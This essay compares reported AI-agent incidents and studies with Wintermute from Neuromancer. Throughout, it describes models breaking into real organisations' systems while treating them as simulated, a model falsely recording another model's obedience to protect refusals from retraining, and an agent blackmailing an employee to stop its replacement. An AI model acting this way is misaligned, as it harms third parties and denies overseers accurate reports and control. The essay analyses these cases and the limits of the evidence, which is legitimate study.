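Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems. In each one, the model was trying to retrieve a hidden piece of information in a security exercise. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt by the models to hide their actions. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

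Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong signs that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model admitted more readily that it might do harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Wintermute has neither excuse, because it knows that the people it kills are real and that nobody has given it permission.

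Experts disagree about how much intention to read into these events. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of AI going rogue hides the decisions of the people who set up the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when these look useful. Mitchell's explanation fits the break-ins well, but it fits the invented people in the AISI case less well because nobody had asked for them.

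### A built-in drive and trained habits

Unlike Marie-France, the developers of a language model don't write a goal into it. They shape its tendencies through training and often can't say afterwards where a particular tendency came from. Anthropic looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single one.

Such tendencies can still resemble goals. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to record whether another model had obeyed its operator, when it had refused on ethical grounds. The instructions warned that a verdict of disobedience would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview falsely recorded that the other model had obeyed in 85.6% of trials. The rate dropped to 16.7% when the instructions reversed the consequence, so that a verdict of obedience would count against compliance. The model seems to have been protecting behaviour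 it valued, much as Bostrom would expect an agent to protect its final goal.

But a stricter definition of obedience cut the false verdicts to 6.7%, mainly because the model began declining to give a verdict. Rewording an instruction would not stop Wintermute from pursuing the merger. Trained tendencies also change between versions. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30%.

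Wintermute also works over a much longer period, waiting twenty years to use a key. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the OpenAI agents worked for a few days. But a project can outlast the agent that starts it. The agent that started the main message board was running short of time, so it gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger allowance. The newcomer then directed the work of hundreds of others.

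Wintermute is also a single mind, with no other agent inside it to object to a killing. The OpenAI agents were mostly copies of the same model, yet they argued, refused requests and sometimes stopped one another. One declined to join the attack on the grounds that it was malicious. Having many agents allowed a kind of veto that Wintermute never faces, but it did not make the group safe, because most agents followed their peers.

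Real agents seem to pressure people mainly when a person controls the next step. The blackmailed employee could cancel the replacement, the maintainer could approve the code, and Jenny could post where Atlas couldn't. The Hugging Face attackers mostly faced software and largely left people alone. These are a few cases, some of which researchers designed or chose because they were interesting, so the pattern may not hold. It does fit the novel, where Wintermute needs a person to supply the password.

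### What tests and incidents can establish

In a test, researchers can change one thing and see what happens. This let Lynch and colleagues tell that the stated consequence affected the false verdicts, and let Hackenburg and colleagues separate the effect of personal information from that of facts. But researchers also choose the situation, and a model may detect that it is being tested, so the rates found in tests don't carry over to ordinary use.

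Incidents involve real victims, and they can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything as serious as the Mythos 5 case. But incidents are a poor guide to how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as its four, but most of those transcripts came from its own testing and training, so the search can't show how common it is in everyday use.

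Motives are hard to establish from either kind of evidence, because researchers depend heavily on what the models write about their own reasoning. In July 2026 Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Its later assessment withdrew that explanation and said Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Readers of *Neuromancer* have the same difficulty with Wintermute's account of itself, but Anthropic could rerun the episode with different evidence and watch what the model did.
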